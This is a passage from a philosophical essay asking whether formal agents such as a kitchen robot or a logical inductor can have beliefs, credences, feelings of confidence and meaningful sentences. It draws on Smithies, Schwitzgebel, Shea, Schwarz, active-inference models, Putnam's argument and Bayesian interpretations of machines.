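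Other philosophers reach Smithies's verdict on Juliet without his theory. Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman reserve "belief" for what governs our thoughtful, rational responses, and Gendler calls the attitude behind our automatic responses "alief". Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, identifies an attractive motive for views that prioritize speech and conscious judgment. Beliefs seem to be intelligent states, and perhaps only linguistic and conscious processes are sophisticated enough to involve them. But Schwitzgebel points out that habits can respond to evidence too. When he starts using a new car park, he may immediately walk a different way after work without thinking about it. Conversely, people often cling to considered opinions because of their politics. Smithies's theory avoids this difficulty, since it allows a conviction to be as unresponsive to evidence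 as Karl's.

### Are judgments beliefs?

Juliet's judgments are momentary episodes, whereas a belief can last for years. Some philosophers conclude that calling a feeling of conviction a belief is a category mistake. In an earlier draft of the paper about Juliet, Schwitzgebel (2008) suggested that occurrent belief does not exist.

Smithies relies on his view that the episode and the standing state are both ways of believing, because they are subject to the same norms. He used to call the episodes judgments rather than beliefs, partly because of slips, in which someone briefly judges something that doesn't reflect her settled view. He now describes a slip as a fleeting belief that conflicts with a more stable one, and this conflict explains why there is something irrational about the slip.

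Slightly different norms apply to feeling convinced and to merely being disposed to feel convinced. If Ana feels convinced, it is rational for her to believe that she now feels convinced, but a mere disposition would not justify that belief. Smithies thinks the norms still overlap enough to count both states as belief.

If he is wrong about this, he would have to stop calling the feeling itself a belief, but he could still say that a disposition to have the feeling is sufficient for belief. Karl would still be a believer if his conviction returned whenever he thought about his spouse. So the objection affects only half of the definition. Schwitzgebel's objection is more serious, since he denies that this disposition is enough without the other dispositions.

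### Does thought have a feel of its own?

Both of Smithies's arguments assume that a non-sensory feeling of conviction exists, which some philosophers deny. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, a post on the Brains blog, describes Peter Carruthers's view that only sensory states are conscious. On this view, what we call conscious thoughts are sensory images in working memory, typically of words we "hear" in inner speech. They affect our behaviour only indirectly, by helping related unconscious beliefs and desires to form. All belief is therefore unconscious, so someone with racist beliefs can't override them with a conscious belief in equality. We learn what we believe through a quick and fallible interpretation of ourselves.

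Smithies relies on the contrast between being convinced of something and being doubtful about it. Suppose the words "there is milk" go through Ana's mind, first as a guess and then, after her housemate texts her, as something settled. If the words and any accompanying images are the same but the experience is different, the difference seems to lie in her attitude. A sceptic can look for other sensory changes. Perhaps her shoulders relax, her inner voice sounds firmer, or she stops picturing black coffee. It is hard to tell by introspection whether the experience would still differ without these changes.

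Smithies could accept a sensory account of conviction and define belief as a disposition to have the relevant sensations, but would still have to explain why Ana's conviction is about milk. Relaxed shoulders feel much the same whether she is reassured about the milk or the rent, so something else would have to connect the sensations with milk. A functionalist will say that the role the words play in her reasoning and behaviour makes this connection.

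If Carruthers is right, there is an even stronger objection to the claim that conviction is necessary for belief. Nobody would have the feeling that Smithies describes, so the claim would imply that nobody believes anything. It is much more plausible that Smithies's theory is false. Schwitzgebel's account would be less affected, because it also includes experiences such as surprise and inner speech, and doesn't require them to be non-sensory.

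### Feeling it true and making it up

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had defended a theory similar to Smithies's in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, Ana believes that there is milk in the fridge if, when she considers the matter, she is normally disposed to feel it true that there is and false that there isn't, whether or not she is prepared to act on this or reason from it. He contrasted belief with acceptance, a policy of using a proposition as a premise in deciding what to think or do. We can adopt such a policy simply by deciding to, which we can't do with a feeling that something is true. A barrister can accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, while feeling sure that he is guilty.

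Cohen identified belief only with the disposition to feel that something is true, so he would not call the passing feeling a belief. He also gave acceptance much of the role in reasoning and action that functionalists give to belief. If a man like Smithies's Karl were disposed to feel it true that there was an impostor, he would believe it without accepting it on Cohen's definitions. This describes Karl neatly, but a functionalist could say that Cohen's acceptance is closer to what she means by belief.

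In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici also makes consciousness necessary for belief, but for a different reason. She asks how we know that our beliefs exist when we aren't thinking about them, since they might be there only when we check. She answers that we have them because we ascribe them to ourselves. Most people are disposed to accept "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as their own opinion when they consider it, and because of that disposition they count as ascribing the content to themselves. This makes it true that they believe it, much as a person can make a salt shaker stand for a getaway car by stipulating that it does.

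On Mendelovici's view, believing something involves taking it to be true, which she explains in terms of what we represent. Ana might represent that it is true that there is milk, or just that there is milk, if we accept by default what we represent. So Ana's belief need not include a special feeling of conviction. But Ana must be capable of conscious experience, because Mendelovici holds that all representation ultimately depends on it.

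This account differs from interpretationism because only the subject's own interpretation counts. If you stipulate that your pen stands for the person with the longest hair on Earth, it represents that person to you and to anyone who goes along with you, but not to the pen. Similarly, if we treat a robot's probability as its opinion about the milk, the probability has that meaning for us but not for the robot.

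Mendelovici's theory may seem to make believing too easy, since we need only ascribe a content to ourselves, and also too demanding, since we must be able to specify that content in some way. She defends both features by arguing that we shouldn't be epistemically to blame for beliefs that we in no sense recognise as our own. Juliet would therefore not believe that black people are less intelligent, although she might have what Mendelovici calls a "trait-belief", a set of dispositions that need not represent anything. We would still be responsible for trying to change such dispositions.

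### A probability that nobody feels

Suppose that the kitchen robot gives "there is milk in the fridge" a probability of 0.97, makes good use of that number and has no experiences. A functionalist can say it has a credence of 0.97, and perhaps also a full belief, depending on how the two are related. Carruthers's view of consciousness gives us no reason to disagree, because on that view our own beliefs are unconscious too. Smithies and Cohen would say the robot doesn't believe that there is milk, since it is never disposed to feel convinced or to feel that it is true. The robot may still do something like accepting that there is milk, if it uses the sentence as a premise. Mendelovici would say the robot has a trait-belief, or an internal state that works like a belief, but no genuine belief.

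In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that an entity without any conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer. We ascribe beliefs partly because we care about what people feel and think inwardly. If someone refused to wear plaid dungarees and called them hideous, but was secretly delighted whenever she saw a pair, we would hesitate to say that she believed they were hideous. He accepts that intuitions probably differ about a being that behaves normally but feels nothing.

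Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*" for everyday use, to cover the behavioural and cognitive dispositions alone. A nursing robot believes* that the pills are in a certain drawer if it goes there at pill time, tells others that they are there and searches for them when they are missing. He expects people to drop the asterisk eventually, which would change the meaning of "belief". The kitchen robot could easily have beliefs* about milk. A logical inductor has a weaker claim to them, because its prices don't lead to any behaviour. Schwitzgebel does count Galen Strawson's imagined "weather watchers" as believers, although they are constitutionally unable to act on their opinions about the weather. But they have experiences characteristic of belief, and the inductor has nothing comparable to make up for its inaction.

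Smithies's two arguments don't directly support his verdict on the robot, which has the functional role of belief without the feeling of conviction. Karl and the mad Martian feel convinced but lack that role. Even if their cases show that feeling convinced is sufficient for belief, they don't show that it is necessary.

Smithies's second premise could support the claim that the robot has beliefs. If every mental state subject to the doxastic norms is a belief, and the robot's states are mental states that ought to fit its evidence and guide its actions, then they are beliefs whether or not it feels anything. Smithies must therefore deny that the norms apply to the robot's states. He already denies that the norms apply to our unconscious representations of syntax, and he holds that a belief is subject to them because of how it disposes us to feel. But a functionalist can say that the norms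 don't apply to representations of syntax because these are largely cut off from the rest of what we think and do. The robot's probability for milk isn't cut off in this way, so to exclude it Smithies needs his separate argument that rationality depends on consciousness.

He could be right about full belief, and the robot could still have a credence of 0.97. He lists confidence and doubt among the cognitive feelings, so a natural extension of his theory would be that a credence is a disposition to feel a certain degree of confidence. The chapter doesn't extend the theory this way, and anyone who did would have to explain, as Ramsey demanded, what makes one feeling of confidence a 0.97 and another a 0.96.

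## What do feelings of confidence do, and can a formal agent have a counterpart?

If a credence is a disposition to feel a particular degree of confidence, two claims that a person considers equally probable should feel equally certain to her. Psychologists can't measure the feeling directly, but they can ask people how confident they are and compare the answers with a calculated probability.

### Do people report probabilities?

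The leading theory in psychology, the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, is that people's confidence in a decision is their estimate of the probability that it is correct. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, tested it on 11 people. On each trial, a participant saw a tilted shape and pressed one of eight buttons to report which of two categories she thought it came from and how confident she was, on a four-point scale. In one task, the shapes in the two categories tilted in opposite directions on average. In the other task, the average tilt in both categories was horizontal, but tilts varied more in one category. The images varied in clarity across six levels.

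In the second task, the best answer depends on how clear the image is. Suppose, for illustration, that tilts in the narrow category have a standard deviation of 3° and those in the wide category 12°. A participant sees a shape that looks tilted by 8°. If the image is clear and her perception has a standard error of 1°, the probability that the shape is from the wide category is 0.84. If the image is so faint that her standard error is 10°, the probability falls to 0.44, because a nearly horizontal shape could easily look tilted by 8°. An ideal observer would answer "wide" for the clear image and "narrow" for the faint one, and would be much less sure of the second answer.

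Adler and Ma compared models by how well they predicted responses left out of the fitting, and treated a difference of more than 5 in the total score as very strong evidence. The Bayesian model scored 2,265 higher than one that ignored clarity (95 per cent interval 498 to 4,253), so people do allow for how well they can see. But two simpler models scored higher than the Bayesian model, even with random noise added to its calculation. They set the boundaries between buttons as a linear or quadratic function of the observer's uncertainty, and scored 1,398 and 1,167 higher respectively. The quadratic model still led by 768 when the Bayesian observer was allowed to be mistaken about how much the tilts varied.

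Adler and Ma tested the Bayesian hypothesis leniently. They didn't tell participants what probability each button stood for, and they let the model put the boundaries between buttons anywhere. The model required only that equal probabilities lead to the same button, apart from noise. The simpler models still fit better, which suggests that people can feel more confident in one answer than in another that is just as likely to be right.

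A study of eleven highly trained people looking at tilted shapes is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and other results are mixed. In *Modality independent or modality specific?*, which covered both visual and auditory decisions, Bayesian models did worse for every participant than models in which people scale the strength of the evidence by their uncertainty. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* found departures from Bayesian predictions when people chose among several options. By contrast, *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* found that reported confidence rose with the calculated probability much as Bayesian models predict. But simple rules can also produce nearly Bayesian behaviour, which weakens this evidence for the Bayesian models.

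People may also differ in what they mean by confidence. Navajas and colleagues (2017), in *The idiosyncratic nature of confidence*, asked people to judge the average of a sequence and say how confident they were. For most participants, confidence reflected the probability of being correct. For about half, it also reflected how precisely they had estimated the average. Suppose Ana estimates that one sequence has an average tilt of 2° to the right, with a standard error of 1°, and that another has an average tilt of 10° to the right, with a standard error of 5°. The probability that the true average is to the right is about 0.98 in both cases. If her confidence also reflects precision, she will be less confident the second time. The study found that these individual patterns were stable over weeks.

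These experiments record button presses, which are evidence of a feeling of confidence only if participants consult that feeling when they choose a button. Shea notes in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that rewards and strategic considerations also affect reported confidence. A poor Bayesian fit does not show that felt confidence differs from credence, since people's credences may not be Bayesian either. To test for a difference, an experimenter would need to compare the same person's reports with her bets. The experiments can show which calculation best predicts a report. Even with the betting data, they could not show whether the person feels anything, because a program that followed the quadratic rule could press the same buttons.

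### When to stop and when to check again

Shea reviews evidence that people use feelings of confidence to control their thinking. Someone who is unsure what she has seen is more willing to give something up to look again. How certain a memory feels affects whether she acts on it. A "feeling of knowing" can come before the memory, as when Ana is sure that she knows a name she can't yet recall. This feeling predicts whether she will recall the name, and if it is absent she may try another way of remembering.

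In reasoning, the corresponding feeling is that an answer is right. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, though the right answer is five. How right the first answer feels predicts how much further they will think. The feeling depends largely on how easily the answer came to mind, so it can lead people to stop thinking too soon. It also responds somewhat to logic, since people tend to feel surer of a conclusion that follows validly.

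The feeling of confidence can also weaken when memory is just as accurate. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, Van den Hout and Kindt (2003) had healthy volunteers operate and check a gas stove in a computer animation. Some then checked the stove repeatedly, while others checked light bulbs. Everyone then checked the stove one last time. The repeated stove checkers remembered this last check as accurately as the others did, but less vividly and in less detail, and they trusted their memory less. Someone who keeps checking until she feels sure may therefore make it harder to stop.

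A robot could use calculation alone to decide whether to check. Suppose the kitchen robot would lose 10 units of value by acting as if there were milk when there is none, and that a second look with its camera uses up 0.5 units and always gives the right answer. At a probability of 0.97 for milk, the expected loss from not looking is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 that looking uses up, so the robot should not look. At 0.90 the expected loss is 1, so it should look.

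A logical inductor doesn't need such a rule, because it doesn't select which questions to work on. Its algorithm calculates the next day's prices in the same way whether today's prices are near 0.5 or near 1.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Shea proposes a further feeling, about a step in reasoning rather than its conclusion. He borrows the philosopher Paul Boghossian's example of a man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, finds himself concluding that there is much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow from the first. Someone can have the same experience with a valid mathematical proof if she understands each line but can't see why one leads to the next.

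There are two objections to the proposal that these cases lack a belief that the conclusion follows from the premises. First, young children and animals seem to reason without having the concept of one thing following from another. Second, the proposal leads to a regress. If Ana needs the belief that her conclusion follows, that belief looks like one more premise, and she would need another belief that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set.

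Shea suggests instead that a feeling of reliability or unreliability accompanies each conscious inference. If Ana knows that Maya is either a doctor or a lawyer, and learns that Maya isn't a doctor, the step to "Maya is a lawyer" feels smooth. People acquire such feelings from experience, including contradictions, failed predictions and other people's reactions. For instance, most of us readily assume that for any property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. After philosophy students learn that this assumption leads to contradictions, they may still be inclined to make it, but a feeling of unreliability makes them hesitate.

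The premises alone trigger the person's disposition to draw the conclusion. The feeling affects how strongly she is inclined to accept it, how confident she is in it and whether she stops to think. The feeling does this without a further belief, so it avoids the regress.

This is a hypothesis. The studies of reasoning that Shea cites measured people's confidence in conclusions, and he extends the idea to the steps between thoughts. He also acknowledges that such monitoring may not always work through feelings, particularly in animals.

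A signal that nobody feels could play much of the role Shea describes. He argues that the feeling of reliability represents something like "this transition is reliable", because it roughly tracks reliability and our thinking relies on it for that reason. An unfelt signal could meet both conditions. Shea does give consciousness a role, since a person can reflect on her feelings of reliability only because they are conscious. He also wants to explain the felt difference between a step that makes sense and one that doesn't, which an agent without experience would lack.

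The algorithm for a logical inductor contains something like Shea's signal. It gives its simulated traders budgets, scales down orders they can't afford and stops any trader that has lost its whole budget. A trader that buys "Maya is a lawyer" when it is cheap compared with "Maya is a doctor or a lawyer" and "Maya is not a doctor" will tend to keep its money and go on influencing prices, while a trader that uses a fallacious pattern will eventually lose its budget. A trader's remaining money therefore reflects how well its pattern has worked and limits its influence on later prices, without any sentence stating that the pattern is reliable. But a low budget never makes the inductor stop and reconsider a step, which is half the function of the feeling Shea describes.

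### What a logical inductor learns about its own prices

An inductor can also represent its prices explicitly, if its language can describe computations. Let $P_n(\phi_n)$ be its price on day $n$ for the $n$th sentence in an efficiently generated list, and choose an interval from $a_n$ to $b_n$ for each day. The introspection theorem covers two cases:

- If the price is inside the interval by at least a small margin, the inductor gives a probability close to 1 to the sentence "my price for $\phi_n$ today is between $a_n$ and $b_n$".
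- If the price is outside by at least a small margin, it gives that sentence a probability close to 0.

The margin and the error both shrink towards zero over time. Early on, the inductor may be badly wrong about its own prices.

We can try to trap such an agent with a sentence about its own prices. A standard technique from logic lets us write, for each day $n$, a sentence $\chi_n$ that is equivalent to "the agent's price for $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 0.5". Once the price is set, anyone who calculates it can tell whether the sentence is true.

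| Price on day $n$ | Is $\chi_n$ true? | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Yes | Buy | $0.70 |
| 0.49 | Yes | Buy | $0.51 |
| 0.50 | No | Sell | $0.50 |
| 0.70 | No | Sell | $0.70 |

Every price appears to be wrong. If a trader could buy at any price below 0.5 and sell at 0.5 or above, it would profit every day.

The definition of a trader rules this out by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys one share at 0.49 and sells one at 0.51 must trade nothing at some price in between, and the inductor can choose that price. The price for $\chi_n$ converges to 0.5, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably predict which side it will fall on. If the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to one half. The introspection theorem still holds, because the price ends up within the margin around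 0.5 where neither of its cases applies.

An inductor also forms expectations about its future prices. In the long run, its price for a sentence in such a list approximately equals the price it expects to give that sentence later. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that some distant digit of π is even, and expects to have calculated the digit by next week. It then expects next week's price to be close to 1 or close to 0, each with probability 0.5, so the average is still 0.5. It might also give a price of 0.5 to a sentence that no proof will ever settle, but expect that price to stay much the same.

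The inductor's expectations can distinguish a question that more computation will answer from one that it won't, even when both have the same price today. This is the closest the inductor comes to a feeling of knowing. The inductor itself doesn't use this information, but a designer could add a program that used it to decide which calculations to do first.

The self-trust theorem says, very roughly, that

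$$P_{\text{now}}(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p) \gtrsim p.$$

For example, conditional on its later price for a conjecture being above 0.95, the inductor now gives the conjecture a probability of at least about 0.95, even if its current probability for the conjecture is low. It treats its later opinion as better informed. This needs qualification for self-referential sentences such as "my price for this sentence next week will be below 0.5". Conditional on next week's price being at least 0.5, that sentence is false, so the inductor should give it a probability near 0. The exact theorem handles such cases by replacing the sharp condition "above $p$" with one that takes effect gradually as the price rises past $p$.

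These theorems reproduce self-monitoring and a kind of trust in one's own judgement without any reference to experience. "Introspection" here means only that some prices accurately describe others. Some philosophers hold that a mental state is conscious if its owner represents herself as being in it in the right way. They might find the introspection theorem more suggestive of consciousness, but they would first have to show that the prices are mental states, and then that one price describes another in the right way. For Smithies, an accurate description would not be enough, because neither price is a disposition to feel anything.

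### Certainty about how things seem

People are often surer of how things look to them than of how things are. In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) argues that a well-designed robot would have a similar difference in confidence for purely practical reasons.

Conditioning requires evidence that is certain, but someone who glimpses a tablecloth in dim light doesn't learn for certain that it is green. Richard Jeffrey proposed instead that the experience changes her credence in green directly, to 0.6 for instance, and that she then adjusts her other credences to fit. He never explained how the experience and her earlier opinions determine the 0.6. An explanation would have to allow for a second look from the same angle, which should hardly change her credence, and one from a different angle, which might.

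Schwarz's solution is to give the robot an extra set of propositions, one for each signal its sensors can send. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the corresponding proposition and conditions on it. These propositions can be bare tags, such as "A" and "B", and needn't describe the electrical events in the sensors. Schwarz calls them "imaginary", by analogy with imaginary numbers, and calls propositions about the world "real".

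Suppose the robot thinks the cloth equally likely to be red, green or blue. It gives tag A a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green, and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When A arrives, its probability for green becomes

$$\frac{\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{4}}{\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{8}} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

If the robot treated a second, identical look as independent evidence, its probability would rise to 2/3. But it can remember that it has just received A and expect A again from the same angle whatever the colour, in which case the second look barely changes its probability.

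In this design, the robot stores imaginary and real propositions in the same database and needn't mark the difference between them. The tags might therefore seem to the robot to describe an extra aspect of reality, one its senses make it certain about. Physical information might not settle which tag is true, however much of it the robot had. The robot could easily conclude that physics leaves something out, even if it lived in an entirely physical world.

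Schwarz suggests that we may be in a similar position. He applies this idea to Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. If her mind has an imaginary dimension, her physical knowledge may not tell her which tag goes with the brain state that red things cause. When she first sees red, she becomes certain of a tag she had been unsure about, though there may be no non-physical fact for her to learn.

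A logical inductor could be in Mary's position too. Suppose its language includes a basic sentence R that serves as a tag, and its deductive process supplies only physical facts, which imply neither R nor its negation. However many of these facts the inductor receives, its probability for R will never converge to 0 or 1. If a camera then adds R to the deductive process, that probability will converge to 1.

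Schwarz doesn't conclude that the robot has experiences, and says his model makes no direct claims about consciousness. One of his reasons is that our conscious experience doesn't simply follow the stimulation of our sense organs. In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye receives a different picture, and the person sees first one and then the other, although the stimulation stays the same. He also doubts that we should call the robot's probabilities for tags degrees of belief. The probabilities are meant to encode how the robot's opinions about the world will change when signals arrive, so the tags need not be true or false.

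His proposal reproduces the certainty we seem to have about our experience, and the apparent gap between experience and physics. It might explain why someone would judge that her experience is non-physical. A dualist can reply that it explains the judgement but not the experience. Even so, the model weakens such judgements as evidence, because if a robot built this way insisted that its sensations had a quality physics couldn't describe, its design would explain the claim whether or not it felt anything.

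### A variable for confidence in one's own plans

Formal models of emotion come closer to how confidence works in human thinking, because their variables affect what the agent does. An early example, *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013), defined valence, the positive or negative character of an emotion, as the rate at which an agent's free energy falls. Free energy is roughly a measure of how badly the agent's model of the world fits what it senses. When the agent's sensations increasingly violate its expectations, valence is negative and the agent learns faster. Joffily and Coricelli also tried to distinguish states such as hope, fear, disappointment and relief by whether the rate of change is itself rising or falling.

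*Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) bases valence on an agent's confidence in its model of how to act. The agent gives each possible plan $i$ a score $G_i$, which is lower if the agent expects the plan to bring what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Before considering its latest observations, it gives the plan a probability $\pi^0_i$ proportional to $e^{-\gamma G_i}$, where $\gamma$ represents its confidence in the scores. At a high $\gamma$ it strongly favours the plan with the lowest score, while at $\gamma = 0$ it ignores the scores.

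The agent then uses its observations to revise the probabilities of its plans from $\pi^0_i$ to $\pi_i$. If we simplify the procedure to one step and write $\beta$ for $1/\gamma$, it updates its confidence by

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} + \sum_i (\pi_i - \pi^0_i)\, G_i.$$

Suppose two plans have scores of 1 and 3, and $\gamma$ starts at 1. The agent initially gives the better plan a probability of 0.88.

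| | Observations favour the better plan | Observations count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Revised probability of the better plan | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Change in $\beta$ | −0.14 | +0.56 |
| New confidence, $\gamma$ | 1.16 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the better plan next time, given the same scores | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The agent becomes more confident when its observations agree with its scores and less confident when they don't. Hesp and colleagues call the signal that drives this change "affective charge". A higher level of the model uses this signal to infer whether the agent is in a positive or negative state, and the inferred state sets how confident the agent is when it next acts.

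They tested the model on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze, with a reward in one arm and a cue that showed which arm it was in. The reward stayed on one side at first, then switched to the other. As the rat learned where to go, it became more confident and its inferred valence turned positive. It stopped visiting the cue and went straight to the reward. After the switch, its confidence fell, its valence turned negative, and it went back to visiting the cue.

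This agent checks again when its confidence drops, which the logical inductor can't do. But its variable $\gamma$ corresponds to confidence in a plan, not to a credence. Ana may be entirely confident in her plan to stop at the shop because she is very unsure whether there is milk in the fridge, and that uncertainty would appear elsewhere in the model. The simulation shows that the proposed mechanism can produce recognisable behaviour, but not that people's feelings work this way. Researchers could then compare the simulated behaviour with people's choices and brain activity.

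Whether such a variable involves experience depends on what we take the model to describe. *Metacognitive Feelings* says that theories of this kind provide "a computational equivalent of valence". That could mean that the calculation plays the same role as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, or that having the feeling just is performing the calculation. The simulation supports at most the first reading, because the rat would behave the same way on either.

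*Consciousness in active inference* defends a view closer to the second. On this account, consciousness arises in a system that evaluates how well its model fits the world, given the kind of creature it is, and uses the result to guide action. Like the system Hesp and colleagues describe, it estimates its confidence in its model of action, but it has to do so at several levels, from adjusting a single movement to judging how much control it has over its life. A defender of this view need not say that the simulated rat feels anything, because its model is so shallow. She would have more reason to attribute feelings to a kitchen robot that monitored its grip on the carton, its plans for the day and its prospects in a changing household.

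A sceptic can point out that we have just calculated a fall in $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.64 on paper without anyone losing confidence. A defender can answer that the figures on paper don't control anything, whereas the same fall in the robot would make it hesitate, look again and change its plans. That is a good reason to say that the robot's variable does the job of a feeling of confidence. Whether it is also a reason to say that the robot feels confident depends on whether there is more to the feeling than doing that job, and Smithies holds that there is.

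## Without experience, would the agent's sentences mean anything?

The kitchen robot can't believe that there is milk in the fridge unless something makes its sentence refer to milk. The sentence is a string of symbols, and a program can combine such strings by following rules, whatever they stand for. Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way mental states are about things. Some of them hold that it comes from conscious experience, in which case a formal agent's sentences would mean something only to the people who read them.

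### Which numbers?

A logical inductor is the simplest case, because it has no camera or motors to connect its symbols with anything. Suppose its deductive process supplies the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code proofs as numbers, so the inductor's language includes the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which means that some number codes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms. Gödel proved that the axioms, if consistent, don't imply their own consistency. If they are also true of the ordinary numbers, as nearly all mathematicians think, they don't imply their own inconsistency either. The inductor may give the sentence a price of 0 on some days, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price can't converge to 0.

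True axioms can be consistent with this false sentence because they are also true in structures other than the ordinary numbers. Suppose we add a new name, $c$, and the infinite list of sentences $c > 0$, $c > 1$, $c > 2$ and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these sentences, and any finite selection is true if $c$ is a large enough ordinary number. So the whole list is consistent with the axioms, and by another of Gödel's theorems there is a structure in which the axioms and the whole list are true.

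Logicians call this structure a non-standard model. It contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra elements such as $c$ that come after all of them. The extra elements obey the axioms too, so $c$ is either even or odd, and $c + 1$ is the other. In some non-standard models, one of the extra elements counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is true in those models, although nobody could write out the "proof".

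A positive price for a false sentence isn't enough to show that the inductor's subject is anything other than the ordinary numbers. Ana can doubt a truth about her fridge and still be thinking about her fridge. But the inductor's prices also have a stranger feature. For each ordinary number, the axioms imply that it doesn't code a contradiction. The prices of "0 codes a contradiction", "1 codes a contradiction" and so on therefore all converge to 0, while the price of "some number codes a contradiction" converges to some $\epsilon$ above 0. If 0, 1, 2 and so on were all the numbers there are, countable additivity would require

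$$\epsilon \leq 0 + 0 + 0 + \dots = 0.$$

The remaining probability is naturally read as the probability that there are extra elements, though de Finetti, who rejected countable additivity, could resist this reading. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the deductive process never supplies evidence against non-standard numbers. They also prove that conditioning all the inductor's prices on "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" gives another logical inductor, for the axioms plus that sentence. So the criterion for being a logical inductor doesn't favour the ordinary numbers.

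More knowledge would not solve the problem. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) cites Haim Gaifman's result that coherent probabilities for sentences amount to a weighted mixture of complete, consistent ways of making them true or false. If all the weight went to the right one, every truth about the ordinary numbers would have probability 1. We could still add $c$ and the same endless list, and the same argument would give a non-standard model in which exactly the same arithmetical sentences are true.

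This affects claims about all numbers much more than claims about particular ones. "The millionth digit of π is a 7" is either true in every model of the axioms or false in every model, so a price of 0.10 for it is equally accurate whichever model we choose.

### Putnam's argument

In *Models and Reality* (1980), Hilary Putnam argued that language in general has the same problem. If only the sentences we accept determine what our words refer to, far too many interpretations make those sentences true. He later gave a version of this argument that swaps the objects our words refer to.

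For example, suppose the kettle and the carton are each other's stand-ins, and everything else is its own. We then reinterpret the robot's language so that "the carton" names the kettle, and "is in the fridge" applies to anything whose stand-in is in the fridge. "The carton is in the fridge" is now about the kettle, but because the kettle's stand-in is the carton, the sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. If we adjust every other name and predicate in the same way, no sentence changes its truth value in any possible world. However accurate the robot's probabilities are, they fit both interpretations.

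The obvious reply is that cartons, not kettles, cause the robot to use the word "carton". Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" along with the theory's other words. Lewis and others objected that Putnam had misunderstood the reply. They thought the word's meaning depends on whether cartons actually cause the robot to use it, not on whether anyone accepts a sentence about the cause. Their objection seems right, but it helps only agents with suitable causal connections to the world.

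### Reading beliefs into a machine

A physical machine does have causal connections. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, asked when we may treat such a machine's internal states as beliefs. Their interpretation consists of a model of how some hidden feature of the world produces the machine's inputs and a map from each state of the machine to probabilities for that feature.

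Let $b_y(h)$ be the probability that the map gives to hypothesis $h$ when the machine is in state $y$, and let $\phi(s \mid h)$ be the probability of input $s$ if $h$ is true. In the simplest case, the hidden feature doesn't change and there are finitely many hypotheses. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input $s$ can take the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$,

$$b_y(h)\,\phi(s \mid h) = b_y(s)\,b_{y'}(h), \quad \text{where } b_y(s) = \sum_h b_y(h)\,\phi(s \mid h).$$

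Bayes' theorem requires the prior times the likelihood to equal the probability of the input times the posterior, so the machine's next state must stand for the belief a Bayesian would adopt.

One of their examples is a machine with two counters, one for each kind of input. Suppose the inputs come from coin flips and both counters start at 1. After three heads and one tail, the counters read 4 and 2. We can treat the machine as estimating the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, using a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution. Each head adds 1 to $a$, each tail adds 1 to $b$, and the probability of heads on the next flip is $a/(a+b)$.

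If we take the counters themselves as $a$ and $b$, the machine began with Beta(1, 1), which makes every bias equally likely, and now expects heads with probability 4/6. If we instead add 1 to each counter before using it, the machine began with Beta(2, 2), which favours biases near one half, and now expects heads with probability 5/8. Both interpretations are consistent, because a head raises $a$ by 1 either way, and there are other consistent interpretations too.

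| What the machine believed at the start | What it believes now | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| Every bias is equally likely: Beta(1, 1) | Beta(4, 2) | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| Biases near one half are likelier: Beta(2, 2) | Beta(5, 3) | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |
| The bias is 0.75 or 0.25, with equal probability | It is 0.75, with probability 0.9 | 0.70 |
| The coin is certainly fair | The coin is certainly fair | 0.50 |

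We can check the interpretation with two possible biases at the last step. After two heads and one tail, the interpretation gives the bias of 0.75 a probability of 0.75, and heads a probability of 0.625. The next flip is a head, which raises the probability of that bias to 0.9. Both sides of the condition equal 0.5625, since 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625 × 0.9.

Not every interpretation is consistent. If we swapped the counters, so that each head raised $b$, the machine would respond to heads by expecting tails, and the condition would fail. And if any input could take a machine from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations would be those, like the last row of the table, on which its beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues point out that we can therefore use experiments on the machine to check whether an interpretation is consistent, but not to choose between two that are.

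The condition also doesn't depend on the machine's surroundings. We have been calling the inputs heads and tails, but they could be fridges with and without milk, and the same states would then give a probability that the next fridge has milk. If we connected the machine to something else tomorrow, it would still have consistent beliefs about coins, though they might all be wrong.

### Adding goals

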